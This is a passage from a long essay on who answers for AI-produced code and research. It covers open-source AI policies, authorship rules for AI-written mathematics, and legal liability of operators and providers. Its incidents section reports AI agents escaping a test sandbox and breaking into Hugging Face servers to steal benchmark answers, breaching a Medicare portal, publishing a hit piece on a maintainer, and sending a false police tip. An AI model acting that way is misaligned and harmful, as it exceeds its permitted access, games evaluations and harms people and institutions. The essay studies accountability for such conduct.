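Cro grants that a good contributor could use a language model, but he thinks it irrational to bet on such people while Zig has a huge pool of others who don't pose that risk. His argument depends on the size of that pool. Hora and colleagues cite estimates that in early 2026 developers used coding agents in close to 30 percent of projects on GitHub and in 76 percent of new ones. As the pool shrinks, a ban turns away more of the people who might have stayed. Zig also prohibits using language models for translation and spelling correction, which most affects people who have difficulty writing English. Scientific Python's templates make an exception for them.

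A project can judge the contributor's record instead. Robles and German found five projects, including the terminal program Ghostty, that let maintainers exempt people they trust from the AI rules. Only 17 of the 209 distinguish new contributors from regular ones, although in the model the chance that a contributor returns matters more than the tool. At least one project, the network documentation program NetBox, has removed its ban on AI-generated pull requests and added instructions for agents.

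Maintainers who refuse other people's AI-written code often use agents themselves. This is mostly consistent with the upkeep argument, because a maintainer who merges her own agent's code will have to maintain it. But a project that refuses generated code on copyright grounds, because nobody knows where it came from, has the same reason to refuse its maintainers' generated code.

The maintainers' agents also weaken the case for refusing contributions to save time. Latent Space's *PR not welcome* describes projects where a team of agents sorts a contribution, reproduces the bug, writes a fix and reviews it before a person merges it. If such help cut Marsh's review from four hours to one, the total time required for a change from someone who never returns would fall from 23 hours to just under 20, and she should accept it. Reducing upkeep time would have a larger effect, though that depends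 on how well agents repair old code. Projects that refuse contributions because reading time is scarce may therefore need to revise their policies fairly soon, but those that want contributors who understand the program need not.

### What maintainers owe their users

In the model, the clinics' interests count only as far as the maintainers choose to include them in V. Whether maintainers are free to leave users' interests out is an old dispute in open source. Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, argued in a post that open source is not about the user. *Who Is Open Source About?* (Lefkowitz, 2026) summarises his view as saying that maintainers offer a gift, and that users should be grateful and have no right to complain. On that view, Marsh may refuse any change for any reason and owes the clinics nothing when the bookings go wrong.

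Lefkowitz, himself a programmer, agrees with Hickey about people who demand free work from volunteers, and about companies that want free support. He objects that calling the software a gift does not explain why anyone publishes it. Maintainers get a reputation that brings them jobs and clients, influence over how other people build things, bug reports, and sometimes new co-developers. Employers get recruits who already know their tools. Lefkowitz concludes that publishing begins a long, mostly unspoken relationship in which each side gives something, and that maintainers should face some social consequences if they ignore it, though he does not yet know what those should be.

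His argument is more convincing for some projects than for others. A company that publishes code to win customers has clearly made an exchange, while a volunteer who put a small tool online and forgot about it has received very little. An obligation to users also doesn't require maintainers to accept their code. It may be a reason to refuse, as when Cro writes that Zig's users have bet on the foundation to give them a good language. But the obligation also limits how maintainers can excuse code they have accepted. If Marsh may turn away code that nobody understands, the clinics can reasonably ask why she let the clock rules in, and she can't answer them by saying "it was a gift".

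## Who may sign a scholarly work that an AI produced

Helen Marsh has to answer the clinics because her project took Peter Lind's change into its own code. Scholarly journals take on much less responsibility. A journal publishes a paper once and rarely touches it again, so a reader who finds a mistake in a proof five years later writes to the author. By signing a paper, an author takes credit for work already done and also promises to answer questions, correct errors and retract the result if it can't be saved.

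The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) makes this promise explicit. Under its recommendations, an author must meet four conditions:

- a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data
- drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content
- final approval of the version to be published
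- agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by ensuring that someone investigates and resolves questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part

The committee added the fourth condition, the only one about the future, in 2013. It also recommends against listing chatbots as authors, because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, gives two reasons for the same rule. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, quotes them in Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026). AI tools do not qualify as authors because "they cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". They are also not legal entities, so unlike a company, they can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licences.

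Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, applies the rule to AI agents that carry out research by themselves. Such an agent can't be an author because nobody can hold it morally responsible. The scientists who use it must oversee it, disclose what it did, and respond to later questions from other scientists and the public.

The editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* could not keep this promise for an editorial they published in their own journal in May 2026. At least nine of its 31 references were to articles that do not exist, or gave the wrong journal or authors. According to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (2026), the publisher asked the authors for details to verify the references, found that their replies did not address the concerns, and retracted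 the piece in November. The case meets every part of Bovens's definition, including the consequence. The publisher could retract the editorial when the authors' answers failed because it controls the journal.

### A wrong sign in October

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI attached a notice explaining the gap to each withdrawn manuscript. It also revised 14 others, repairing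 proofs, correcting statements and replacing an obsolete citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised that one error had spread to three manuscripts and suspected there would be more.

It is not clear who first noticed the wrong sign; anyone able to follow the argument, inside or outside OpenAI, could have done so. But withdrawing the manuscripts required control of the repository that held them, which OpenAI had. OpenAI also had staff who had just worked on the release, and it was getting a good deal of press attention. A spokesperson said that the company tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws a paper it can't repair, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议*, 2026).

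Suppose that a graduate student finds another wrong sign in 2036. The provider has retired the model, the people who prepared the manuscripts have changed jobs, and nobody monitors the release any more. Whom she should write to and who can attach a notice to the manuscript depend partly on whose name is on it.

### Only humans may sign

The main statement of this position in mathematics is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which came out of a 2025 conference in Leiden. Alper, Barany and colleagues write that "Credit and responsibility continue to belong to humans within the mathematical community" and that mathematicians should not give either to automated systems. When authors use automated techniques, responsibility for correct arguments and for complete and accurate citations "remains exclusively with the human authors". Both clauses reflect a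 value listed near the top of the declaration, that results belong to specific authors who take the credit and answer for correctness. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the text, and more than 3,300 people had signed it by about the end of July.

The position does not require the human to have done the work alone. Denmark's culture minister told an entrepreneur who had used AI on his autobiography that he had not written it himself. Bjerre (2026) replies in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship* that an author is the person who can answer for a text, and need not be its only source. Losing the ability to understand, judge and redirect the work would count against the entrepreneur's claim to authorship.

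If OpenAI had followed this rule in October, at least one person would have had to vouch for each manuscript. At a week per manuscript, one expert would need nearly fourteen years to check all 722. So the release would have been much smaller or much slower, and some mathematicians would have welcomed that. The student in 2036 would also have a named person to write to. If the author didn't reply and the manuscript had appeared in a journal, she could write to the journal's editor.

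All this depends on signers reading what they sign. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) describes reviewing for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms. At least 12 of the 42 papers assigned to him were poor and relied heavily on AI. The people who submitted one of the papers confirmed that they had never read it. They had generated it entirely with language models to see whether it would get past human referees, and they planned to train their system on the referees' comments. In medicine, Retraction Watch reported that Maxim Topaz and colleagues had audited nearly 2.5 million papers. About one in 277 from the first weeks of 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023, even though these papers also had human authors.

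The ICMJE criteria also create a problem because an author must meet all four. Someone who typed one prompt and received a finished proof has trouble meeting the first, a substantial contribution to the work, and the model can't meet the fourth, accountability for it. On a strict reading, such a proof has no eligible author, and a journal that follows the rule could not publish it until some person had contributed enough to qualify. That requirement might be reasonable, since a person who reworks a proof until she can explain it has made a real contribution. But the rule then determines who must be found to sign the proof and no longer describes who produced it.

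### A company may sign for its model

OpenAI bases its position on this last point. Its May 2026 paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, a question about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane, listed only "OpenAI" as author. When it released ten further results in the summer, it said that putting people's names on a proof that came wholly from an AI would give a false picture of what the AI had done, and of the real intellectual work that people do. Its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and put the proofs into a form a computer can check. "We take responsibility for their correctness", the company wrote in a statement that Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, reproduces in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*.

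So OpenAI separates credit from responsibility, which the declaration keeps together. It credits the system with the arguments and answers for them itself. One of the declaration's authors told Harris that it was "extremely political" of OpenAI to take all the responsibility and none of the credit. A reader of Harris's blog proposed the opposite, that whoever will take the blame for a publication's bad points should get the credit for its good ones. In practice OpenAI does get credit, since the results advertise its model. The student in 2036 has more reason to care whether the company will still keep its promise than how it divides the credit.

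Not all the organisations that set authorship rules would accept the byline. A company passes COPE's second test, though its commercial interest in the result would make its declaration of conflicts awkward. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large computer science publisher, requires every author to be an identifiable human and does not currently permit collective authorship. Harris points out that OpenAI would have to find human authors before it could publish any of the ten results in an ACM journal.

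In a post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow accepts OpenAI's byline for the unit distance paper. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had told him that the whole company achieved the result and that it would be wrong to single out the few people who prompted the model and checked the proof. Fortnow compares the paper with the one on the Higgs boson, which has only "ATLAS Collaboration" on its author line and lists nearly three thousand people at the end. He thinks that if OpenAI published its paper formally, it should list everyone who worked on the model and name at least one corresponding author.

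He then considers an outsider who solves an open problem with a released model, perhaps with a single prompt. He would not make OpenAI a co-author, because he thinks a model becomes a tool once its maker releases it. This is an odd way to assign credit, since the same model could have produced the same proof in the same way a month before its release. It makes more sense as a way to decide who answers for the work, because only the company could have decided to publish before the release, and the outsider makes that decision afterwards.

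In October the company byline worked well. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 within about a day, faster than most journals would. A company can also outlast the employees who did the work. But OpenAI has existed for only about eleven years, so the student is relying on it to last about that long again and to still have someone who can judge her objection. OpenAI is also the author, publisher and archive, so if it ignored her, no editor could put a notice on the manuscript. She would have to publish her correction elsewhere and hope that readers found it.

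Institutions that investigate misconduct are also set up to investigate people. Howlett's August article, *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, reported objections to how OpenAI had handled its ten results. Sweden has a national board that examines such charges against researchers. In 2026 it considered and dismissed a complaint, passed on by a professor's university, about references in her book. When a paper is signed only by a company, a complainant has no university to approach.

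### The model may be named

*What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*, published in Quanta Magazine in November 2026, reports that Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author of papers. *What does generative AI mean for science?*, by Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, describes an earlier experiment from February, when four physicists posted a preprint that listed Kevin Weil of OpenAI as a fifth author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2.

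The best argument for naming a model as an author comes from mathematicians outside the companies. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, imagines an AI that reads the literature, chooses problems, solves them, and translates its solutions into a form a computer can check. A human would then have nothing to take credit or responsibility for. Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about stacking spheres, agrees. Both gave this as a reason for not signing the declaration and consider an AI the legitimate author of the unit distance result.

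Gowers is persuasive about credit. If a byline is meant to record who found the proof, a human name on it would be false. He is less persuasive about responsibility, even if the computer's check leaves no doubt that the proof is correct. (How far such checks can stand in for an author is a question for the view that relies on records.) One of OpenAI's October revisions concerned an obsolete citation, and the declaration makes authors answerable for citations too. Someone has to decide whether an earlier mathematician should have been mentioned, and change the paper if so.

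If the October manuscripts had named the model, OpenAI would still have withdrawn them, as it did, because the model could not have. In late November OpenAI and Anthropic each posted a proof that two classes of computational problems, VP and VNP, are different, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* links to both in the companies' repositories. The company holding the repository controls the record, whichever name is on the paper. The student in 2036 could ask a newer Claude her question and might get a repaired proof, but she would still need someone at Anthropic to post it.

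Another reader of Harris's blog would list the AI as a co-author with no responsibility of its own. Under ACM's rules, the human co-author already answers for the whole paper, so no accountability would be lost. The paper would have the honest record Gowers wants, and the student would have an address to write to. This arrangement fails only when no human is willing to be the co-author.

Fortnow imagines writing a paper by email with a student, each contributing equally, and then discovering that the student had mostly been passing the emails to ChatGPT and sending back its replies. He says the student should come off the paper, but that it would feel strange to sign it alone. Under the reader's proposal, he would sign with ChatGPT. Under the declaration, he would sign alone and disclose what had happened. That would still feel strange, but anyone with a question would know whom to ask. He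 also imagines an AI mathematician that takes no prompts and occasionally writes a paper, and suggests that its author is whoever built it. He offers no answer for the case where someone merely tells an ordinary agent to be a research mathematician.

### Dead, invented and collective authors

Human authors can also be unable to answer for their work, and publishers have long dealt with this. Someone who dies before publication can't approve the final version or agree to be accountable. ACM still lets the surviving co-authors list that person as a co-author, with permission from the estate or next of kin. The family consents to the use of the name but is unlikely to defend the work. That duty falls on the living co-authors, each of whom takes full responsibility for the content. When the only author of a published paper dies, the duty falls on the journal and any readers who still care about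 the result.

ACM also accepts pseudonyms, as long as it has accurate contact details. Readers may not know who the author is, but the publisher does and can pass on their questions.

Nicolas Bourbaki is the shared pseudonym under which a group of mathematicians, most of them French, has published a treatise on the foundations of their subject since the 1930s. Members traditionally retire at fifty and are replaced by younger ones, so the people who correct a volume today may not have been born when its first edition appeared. They answer for Bourbaki because they agreed to when they joined, and they can do so because they are mathematicians who have argued over the text line by line. ACM's current rules would exclude the group, which suggests that banning collective authors is a rather blunt way to secure accountability.

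Large physics collaborations have written rules for who counts as an author. Harris discusses them in *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, a post on his blog Silicon Reckoner, drawing on the historian Peter Galison's account. One collaboration at Stanford decided in 1988, years before it had any measurements, that all its physicists would sign every physics paper and its engineers would sign the first. Another, at Fermilab near Chicago, required authors in 1994 to spend twelve hours a week on a range of tasks. No member of such a group understands the whole experiment, but the corresponding author can find the member who understands the part in question.

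Of these, Bourbaki is the closest model for a company that wants to sign for its AI. The name would need to stand for identifiable people who have agreed to look after the work, can understand it, and will recruit successors. Fortnow's corresponding author would be a start. OpenAI says "we take responsibility" but doesn't say who will do so after its current staff leave.

### Harris on authorship as a political choice

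Harris belongs to the working group that wrote the declaration, but he does not claim that logic proves its position. He argues that "author" is a social category, and a fairly recent one according to the philosopher Michel Foucault. The physicists' changing rules show that people decide who counts as an author. Reserving authorship for humans therefore expresses values about how a community should live, which is what he means by calling the choice political. He considers Gowers and Hales's view perfectly valid, but says they can't prove it either.

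He himself thinks that only something that intends to be an author should count as one, so if a pile of blocks fell over and spelled out a proof, the blocks would not be its author. On responsibility, he cites the gas leak at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, where courts spent decades on who was to blame and nobody blamed the tank that leaked. But he considers these arguments irrelevant, because he expects mathematicians to settle the matter politically.

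He is right that no definition of "author" will force Gowers to sign, but some rules still suit a given purpose better than others. Naming only the model gives readers little help in finding someone to ask about the work, while allowing only human names makes it hard to record that a model found a proof. A paper could carry two lines, one for where the argument came from and one for who will answer questions about it. Some medical journals already ask one author to act as guarantor for the whole paper.

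### What authors disclose

People write most papers with some help from AI, and the only sign of how the work came about is a voluntary statement. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) counted these statements in the 152 preprints in classical analysis and representation theory that appeared during one week in September.

| Statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
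| None | 85 | 55.9% |
| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |

Authors thus declared some use of AI in 40 percent of the papers. By late November the figure for new mathematics papers was about half, according to Quanta's article on authorship. De Bie thinks his count probably underestimates actual use. Papers that don't mention AI are hard to interpret, though, because an author who used none may see no reason to say so.

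He also wrote to every paper's authors, asking them to add a statement or improve the one they had. When he published the count, he had received 33 replies, some written by AI. Some authors refused to say which model they had used. The response was modest given that the papers were only weeks old, although the authors might have answered a question about a lemma more readily than a stranger's request about their methods.

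De Bie thinks a good statement says which model helped with which theorem and whether it explored, proved or reviewed. Such detail would help the student in 2036 more than a general acknowledgement, because it would show her which steps the signer may never have worked out personally. Authors may soon have less choice about including a statement, because Springer told a journal board on which De Bie serves that it would require AI statements in all new submissions by the end of 2026. Kretschmer wants detailed disclosure to be compulsory everywhere, but SODA already had such a rule, and it was so vague that authors who broke it rarely faced any penalty.

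Mathematicians have so far had a strong reason to sign papers, which bring them jobs and reputation. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect that reason to weaken now that a model can produce a decent result within an hour. They want departments to hire based more on talks, discussion and oral examination, and less on lists of publications. If papers do less for their authors' careers, fewer people may be willing to answer for one ten years later. But Etingof and Gerovitch also include repairing the existing literature among the jobs mathematicians should take up. A department that hired people to do this would depend less on whether a paper's original author could still be reached.

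## The view that the operator or provider should be liable

On this view, the law should make the operator or the provider pay when agent-written work does harm, because there is usually an organisation behind the work. A university department can keep correcting papers after their authors have left, because it has a budget and can replace its staff. Similarly, the provider whose agent wrote the clinics' clock rules may still be in business long after it has retired the model, and when a company uses agents, the operator is often an employer rather than a lone developer. Organisations have assets that a court can seize, they can buy insurance, and they choose how and where to deploy an agent. It is harder to say which of the two should pay, but providers have already stated their position in the contracts that users accept.

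### What users agree to

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents from nine providers of AI coding tools, as they appeared online in February 2026. The providers let users own or use what the tools produce but, as Farrag and Saber also found, leave them responsible for it. Under GitHub's terms for Copilot, for example, users must make sure that its suggestions do not break the law or infringe anyone's rights. OpenAI's users must check that output is accurate and suits their purpose, with human review where appropriate.

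Some providers also require an indemnity, which is a promise to cover somebody else's losses. JetBrains requires one for claims relating to what users put into its AI tools and what the tools produce. If Peter Lind had accepted a term like that and the clinics sued the provider, the provider could try to make him cover its losses. If he sued the provider himself, he would recover much less. Anthropic's consumer terms, for example, cap its total liability at the amount the user paid or $100, whichever is greater.

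Business customers can get better terms than consumers. OpenAI indemnifies enterprise customers against some claims about output, unless they switched off or ignored the relevant safety features. So a volunteer on a consumer plan may carry a risk that the provider would cover for a large company.

Treude thinks these terms made sense when a model only suggested code and a person decided what to do with it. They don't distinguish between using a tool and delegating a task, so the user is just as responsible when the agent has planned and carried out the whole change. Providers did anticipate delegation. Anthropic's terms cover outputs and also "Actions", which include operations on other software, and users take the risk of both.

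The contract terms may settle whether Lind or the provider ultimately bears the loss, but they can't remove any claim the clinics have against either, because the clinics aren't parties to the contract.

### The case for making an organisation pay

The economic argument, made in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), is that liability gives companies a financial reason to test for risks and build protections before release. The provider of the clinics' agent could have tested how the agent handles facts that governments change, such as clock rules and tax rates, and improved it for every project at once, while Lind could have caught the mistake in only one project.

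A court can also find an organisation long after a session has ended. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. Cowen and Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, say that OpenAI would be a clear target if Hugging Face wanted to sue. OpenAI had created the models, removed their safety guardrails for testing and run the benchmark. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, makes the argument in the title but adds that it does not cover agents with no owner.

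Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that existing rules are enough to hold the company liable, including those that make employers answer for employees and those that attribute conduct to corporations. Adrian McCullagh, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), objects to calling AI systems agents in the legal sense, because they cannot give legal assent or hold property. But he too concludes that they can't bear responsibility themselves.

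Dividing the loss between operator and provider is harder. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) explains that an agent may cause harm in a way that the user did not fully choose and the developer did not specifically foresee. He distinguishes pure tool use, collaborative planning and autonomous drift. Pure tool use stays under the ordinary rules about defective products and missing warnings. For the rest of his framework, he draws on how the common law treats people who act together. Lind asked only for a faster calendar, and the agent decided to copy the clock rules. If Lind and the agent had worked out that plan together, the case against Lind would be stronger.

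### Rajagopalan and the missing defendant

Shruti Rajagopalan, a researcher at the Mercatus Center, examines what happens when there is nobody to sue. Her 2026 article, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, starts with the history of non-human legal persons, including Roman associations, corporations, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and rivers. Each had human officeholders acting for it, who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced under the law. An AI agent can act without legal status, and sometimes without an identifiable human acting for it.

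She sorts deployments into three kinds:

- One firm builds the agent and deploys it.
- The developer and the deployer are separate, but both are known.
- Nobody can identify a developer or a deployer.

Lind and his provider are separate parties, but both are known. If a stranger altered a downloaded model, ran it on a private machine and submitted code from a throwaway account, there would be nobody to identify.

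Rajagopalan tests each kind against five legal doctrines. The clinics are not her example, but they show how the doctrines differ.

| Doctrine | Who pays | Whom the clinics might pursue |
|---|---|---|
| Agency law | The party on whose behalf somebody acted | Lind, or his employer if he was at work |
| Products liability | The maker or seller of a defective product | The agent's provider, or a company selling the booking program |
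| Enterprise liability | The business whose activity caused the loss | The provider, or a firm that runs agents for profit |
| Negligence | Anyone who owed a duty of care and was careless | Lind, if he submitted code he had not read |
| Strict liability | Whoever is responsible for a risky activity, however careful | Whoever set the agent running |

Known parties can argue about which of them should pay, but all five doctrines fail when the parties are unknown. According to the abstract, the doctrines fail at different points, but all because there is no one to bear the responsibility. Agency law requires a principal, products liability a maker, enterprise liability a business, and negligence somebody whose care a court can judge. Even strict liability, which demands the least proof, fails because the clinics would still have to name a defendant, though they would not have to show that anyone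 was careless.

Making the agent a legal person would not fix this, in her view. The court would have a name to write at the top of the case, but no representative to question, no assets, and no way to stop the agent. She proposes six layers of rules instead, which she takes from the regulation of aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers:

1. Registration puts on record who stands behind the agent.
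2. Identification makes the agent present its registered identifier whenever it acts.
3. Verification lets others check that the identifier is genuine.
4. Financial responsibility requires backing in proportion to what the agent may do.
5. Lifecycle traceability preserves the link to a responsible party over time.
6. Suspension allows the authorities to stop the activity.

Enforcement would depend on denying services to unregistered agents. In passages that Cowen and Pearson quote, Rajagopalan compares such an agent to a "stateless vessel", which any law-abiding provider may refuse to serve. Broughel, in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, notes that nobody forces such a ship to register, but it has trouble finding a port. The equivalent of ports for agents would be companies that rent out computing power or process payments. For code, they could include a host such as GitHub.

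These layers suit code less well than ships, because code keeps running after the agent that wrote it has stopped. Suspending the clinics' agent would prevent its next pull request but would not remove the copied clock rules. The registration and financial backing would have to last as long as the code is in use, perhaps many years after the agent's final session.

Merged code also complicates her third kind of deployment, because the clinics could identify Helen Marsh, who merged the clock rules, even if a stranger's agent had written them. A legal search for a responsible human may therefore lead to an unpaid maintainer.

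### Registration as a reward

Kevin Werbach also wants a register of agents, but he would rely on incentives to fill it. In *Agents, Inc* (2026), he proposes three tiers of registration, modelled partly on corporate law. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration gives the people behind the agent legal protections and records the agent's attributes, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists as its function, responsible deployer, access to data and degree of autonomy. Full registration adds a surety bond, which is money a third party guarantees in case of a claim, and a dispute-resolution contract that both people and software can read.

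The incentive is limited liability, which caps what the people behind a registered agent can lose. Courts could lift the cap in cases of abuse, as they sometimes do with companies. Werbach expects the register to give insurers enough information to price the risk, so the system could sustain itself without a government mandate.

His scheme might therefore start sooner than one that depends on compulsory registration. But the clinics could receive less, because if Lind's firm had registered its agent, the cap that persuaded it to register would also limit what it had to pay them. Arbel and colleagues, who favour compulsory registration, point out that market pressure works only where people can choose whom they deal with. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no such choice. The clinics chose a booking program but not the agent that changed it, and their patients chose neither.

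Limited liability has another weakness, which Claudio Zucca describes in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). He writes about making AI systems legal persons, but the problem applies to any scheme that gives each agent its own liability cap. Suppose a firm with $1 million runs 100 agents, and one of them causes a $500,000 loss, which the firm can pay in full. If the firm had first put each agent in a separate entity with $10,000, the victim would get only $10,000. New entities cost almost nothing to create, so requiring a minimum amount of capital in each one does little to stop firms from splitting up their assets this way.

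Suppose all 100 agents use one model, and the same defect makes each of them cause that loss. The total is $50 million, and the firm's $1 million covers 2 percent of it however the firm arranges its entities. Insurers would struggle too, because they rely on most customers not having a loss at the same time. Zucca concludes that the most important factor is the incentive of the model's developer, who under current rules bears only a small fraction of the harm that the model's defects cause. His argument supports making the provider liable, since only the provider can correct a defect in the model itself.

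### What the law requires over time

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes furthest towards this view. The EU adopted it in October 2024, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that reach the market after that date. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the main changes. Software and AI systems count as products, and their producers are liable for defects without proof of fault, including defects that arise from learning after deployment. If a claimant shows damage and the producer withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective.

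The directive's time limits suit work that lasts longer than the agent that produced it. An injured person can generally claim up to ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for some injuries that are slow to appear. Within that period, she has three years to sue from when she knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the party responsible. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply a necessary safety update, if updating the product was within its control.

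It would still do little for the clinics. Only individuals can claim, for harms such as injury, damage to private property or lost personal data. A patient who missed urgent treatment because of the wrong booking might have a case, but a clinic that lost a week's income would not. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, which should protect Marsh and Lind. A company that builds the free program into a product it sells is liable for defects in the volunteers' code too. It is less clear whether the agent's provider would be liable, since the defect was in a change that other people had accepted and published.

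The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU regulation, requires manufacturers to maintain the security of their products. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report security flaws that attackers are exploiting, and the main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then handle security flaws for at least five years, unless they expect the product to be in use for less time. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must report it to the maintainers and share any fix it has written, which is help that maintainers have rarely been able to demand from companies.

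The regulation sets lighter duties for open-source stewards, which are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with authorities and report some serious flaws, but it does not face fines. An individual volunteer is not a steward. These duties concern security, so they would probably not require anyone to act if the clock rules only put appointments an hour off.

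The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, could have helped the clinics more by making it easier for individuals and businesses to get evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal. The clinics would therefore have to rely on each country's ordinary law.

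California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or blame someone else's carelessness. Under this law, Lind could not defend himself by saying "the agent did it", but he could still argue that he could not have known that the clocks would change. Matthias's worry about unpredictable machines therefore still applies, because defendants can argue that they could not have foreseen the harm.

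In most American cases, a claimant would also have to fit the facts into older law. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, a law firm's guide, predicts that negligence will become the main basis for product claims because it is flexible and depends on the facts. Courts could ask whether a company took reasonable care in choosing an AI vendor. A vendor might also face claims that it failed to warn customers about foreseeable risks. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still sees essential gaps, especially for model developers. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems.

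### Three incidents in 2026

In February an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun sent a pull request to matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in Python. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed it, and the agent published a blog post attacking him by name. Shambaugh's series of posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), describes what followed. About a week later the operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The operator had left the agent running for days after the attack, and had switched between models from several providers so that no single company saw everything the agent did. The agent then became inactive on GitHub.

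Shambaugh received an explanation of sorts within about a week, but no name. He had nobody he could readily sue, and the providers had a good argument that none of them had directed the attack. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose a register that would work like a licence plate, letting an injured person trace an agent without publishing its owner's name. The register might have helped Shambaugh if GitHub had required agents to use it. Broughel concedes that people will evade such systems with false identities and shell companies, as they already do in banking. He would judge the rules by whether they improve behaviour at the margin.

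The company involved in the Australian case was easy to identify. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI later published accounts of its agents' misconduct and had released 19 by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

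In July Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic then searched its records for similar behaviour and published its findings in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

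Unlike a hidden operator, both companies gave a public account under their own names, and Anthropic also changed how it ran its tests. In Bovens's terms, the government or the police had an actor to question, and that actor's reputation suffered some damage. But the companies took two or three months to tell the affected public bodies what had happened. A firm that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for it but also to keep quiet about what it finds, so liability probably needs to be combined with a duty to report.

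These cases are a limited test of the view. Anthropic was running its own model, and OpenAI apparently was too, so nobody had to divide the blame between provider and operator. The harm was also minor and came to light within months. If the Philadelphia case had involved a merged change that failed two years later instead of a tip, the company might have had far fewer records to search.

### Volunteers, closed companies and control

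Operator liability is hardest to defend when the operator is a volunteer. Lind used an agent to improve a free program and earned nothing from it. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online forum discussion, includes a comparison of AI to farm animals, whose owner pays for the damage they do regardless of intent. But a farmer earns money from the animals and can fence them in. Cowen and Pearson point to the thousands of people who run OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with much the same settings and care. If one of those agents does serious harm, its owner is liable largely because of bad luck.

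Defenders can answer that drivers accept similar bad luck and insure against it. Drivers do so because they need their cars, but a programmer who had to buy insurance before sending a patch to a free project would probably not send it. The European exemption for non-commercial software seems a better answer, but under it clinics that downloaded the booking program for free may have to bear the loss, while clinics that bought it from a company have someone to pursue.

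Making the provider liable could fill that gap. The provider may have charged Lind for the agent even though the clinics paid nothing for the program, and it could spread the cost of rare mistakes over all its customers. When the software is free, this argument is stronger than any argument for making the operator pay.

A company that operates agents may also close before anyone discovers the fault. It may have been an empty shell from the start, or its owner may have died. Even a company that survives can owe more than it has. Cowen and Pearson, using Steven Shavell's term, call this the "judgment-proof problem": the threat of liability deters people only up to the value of what a court could take from them.

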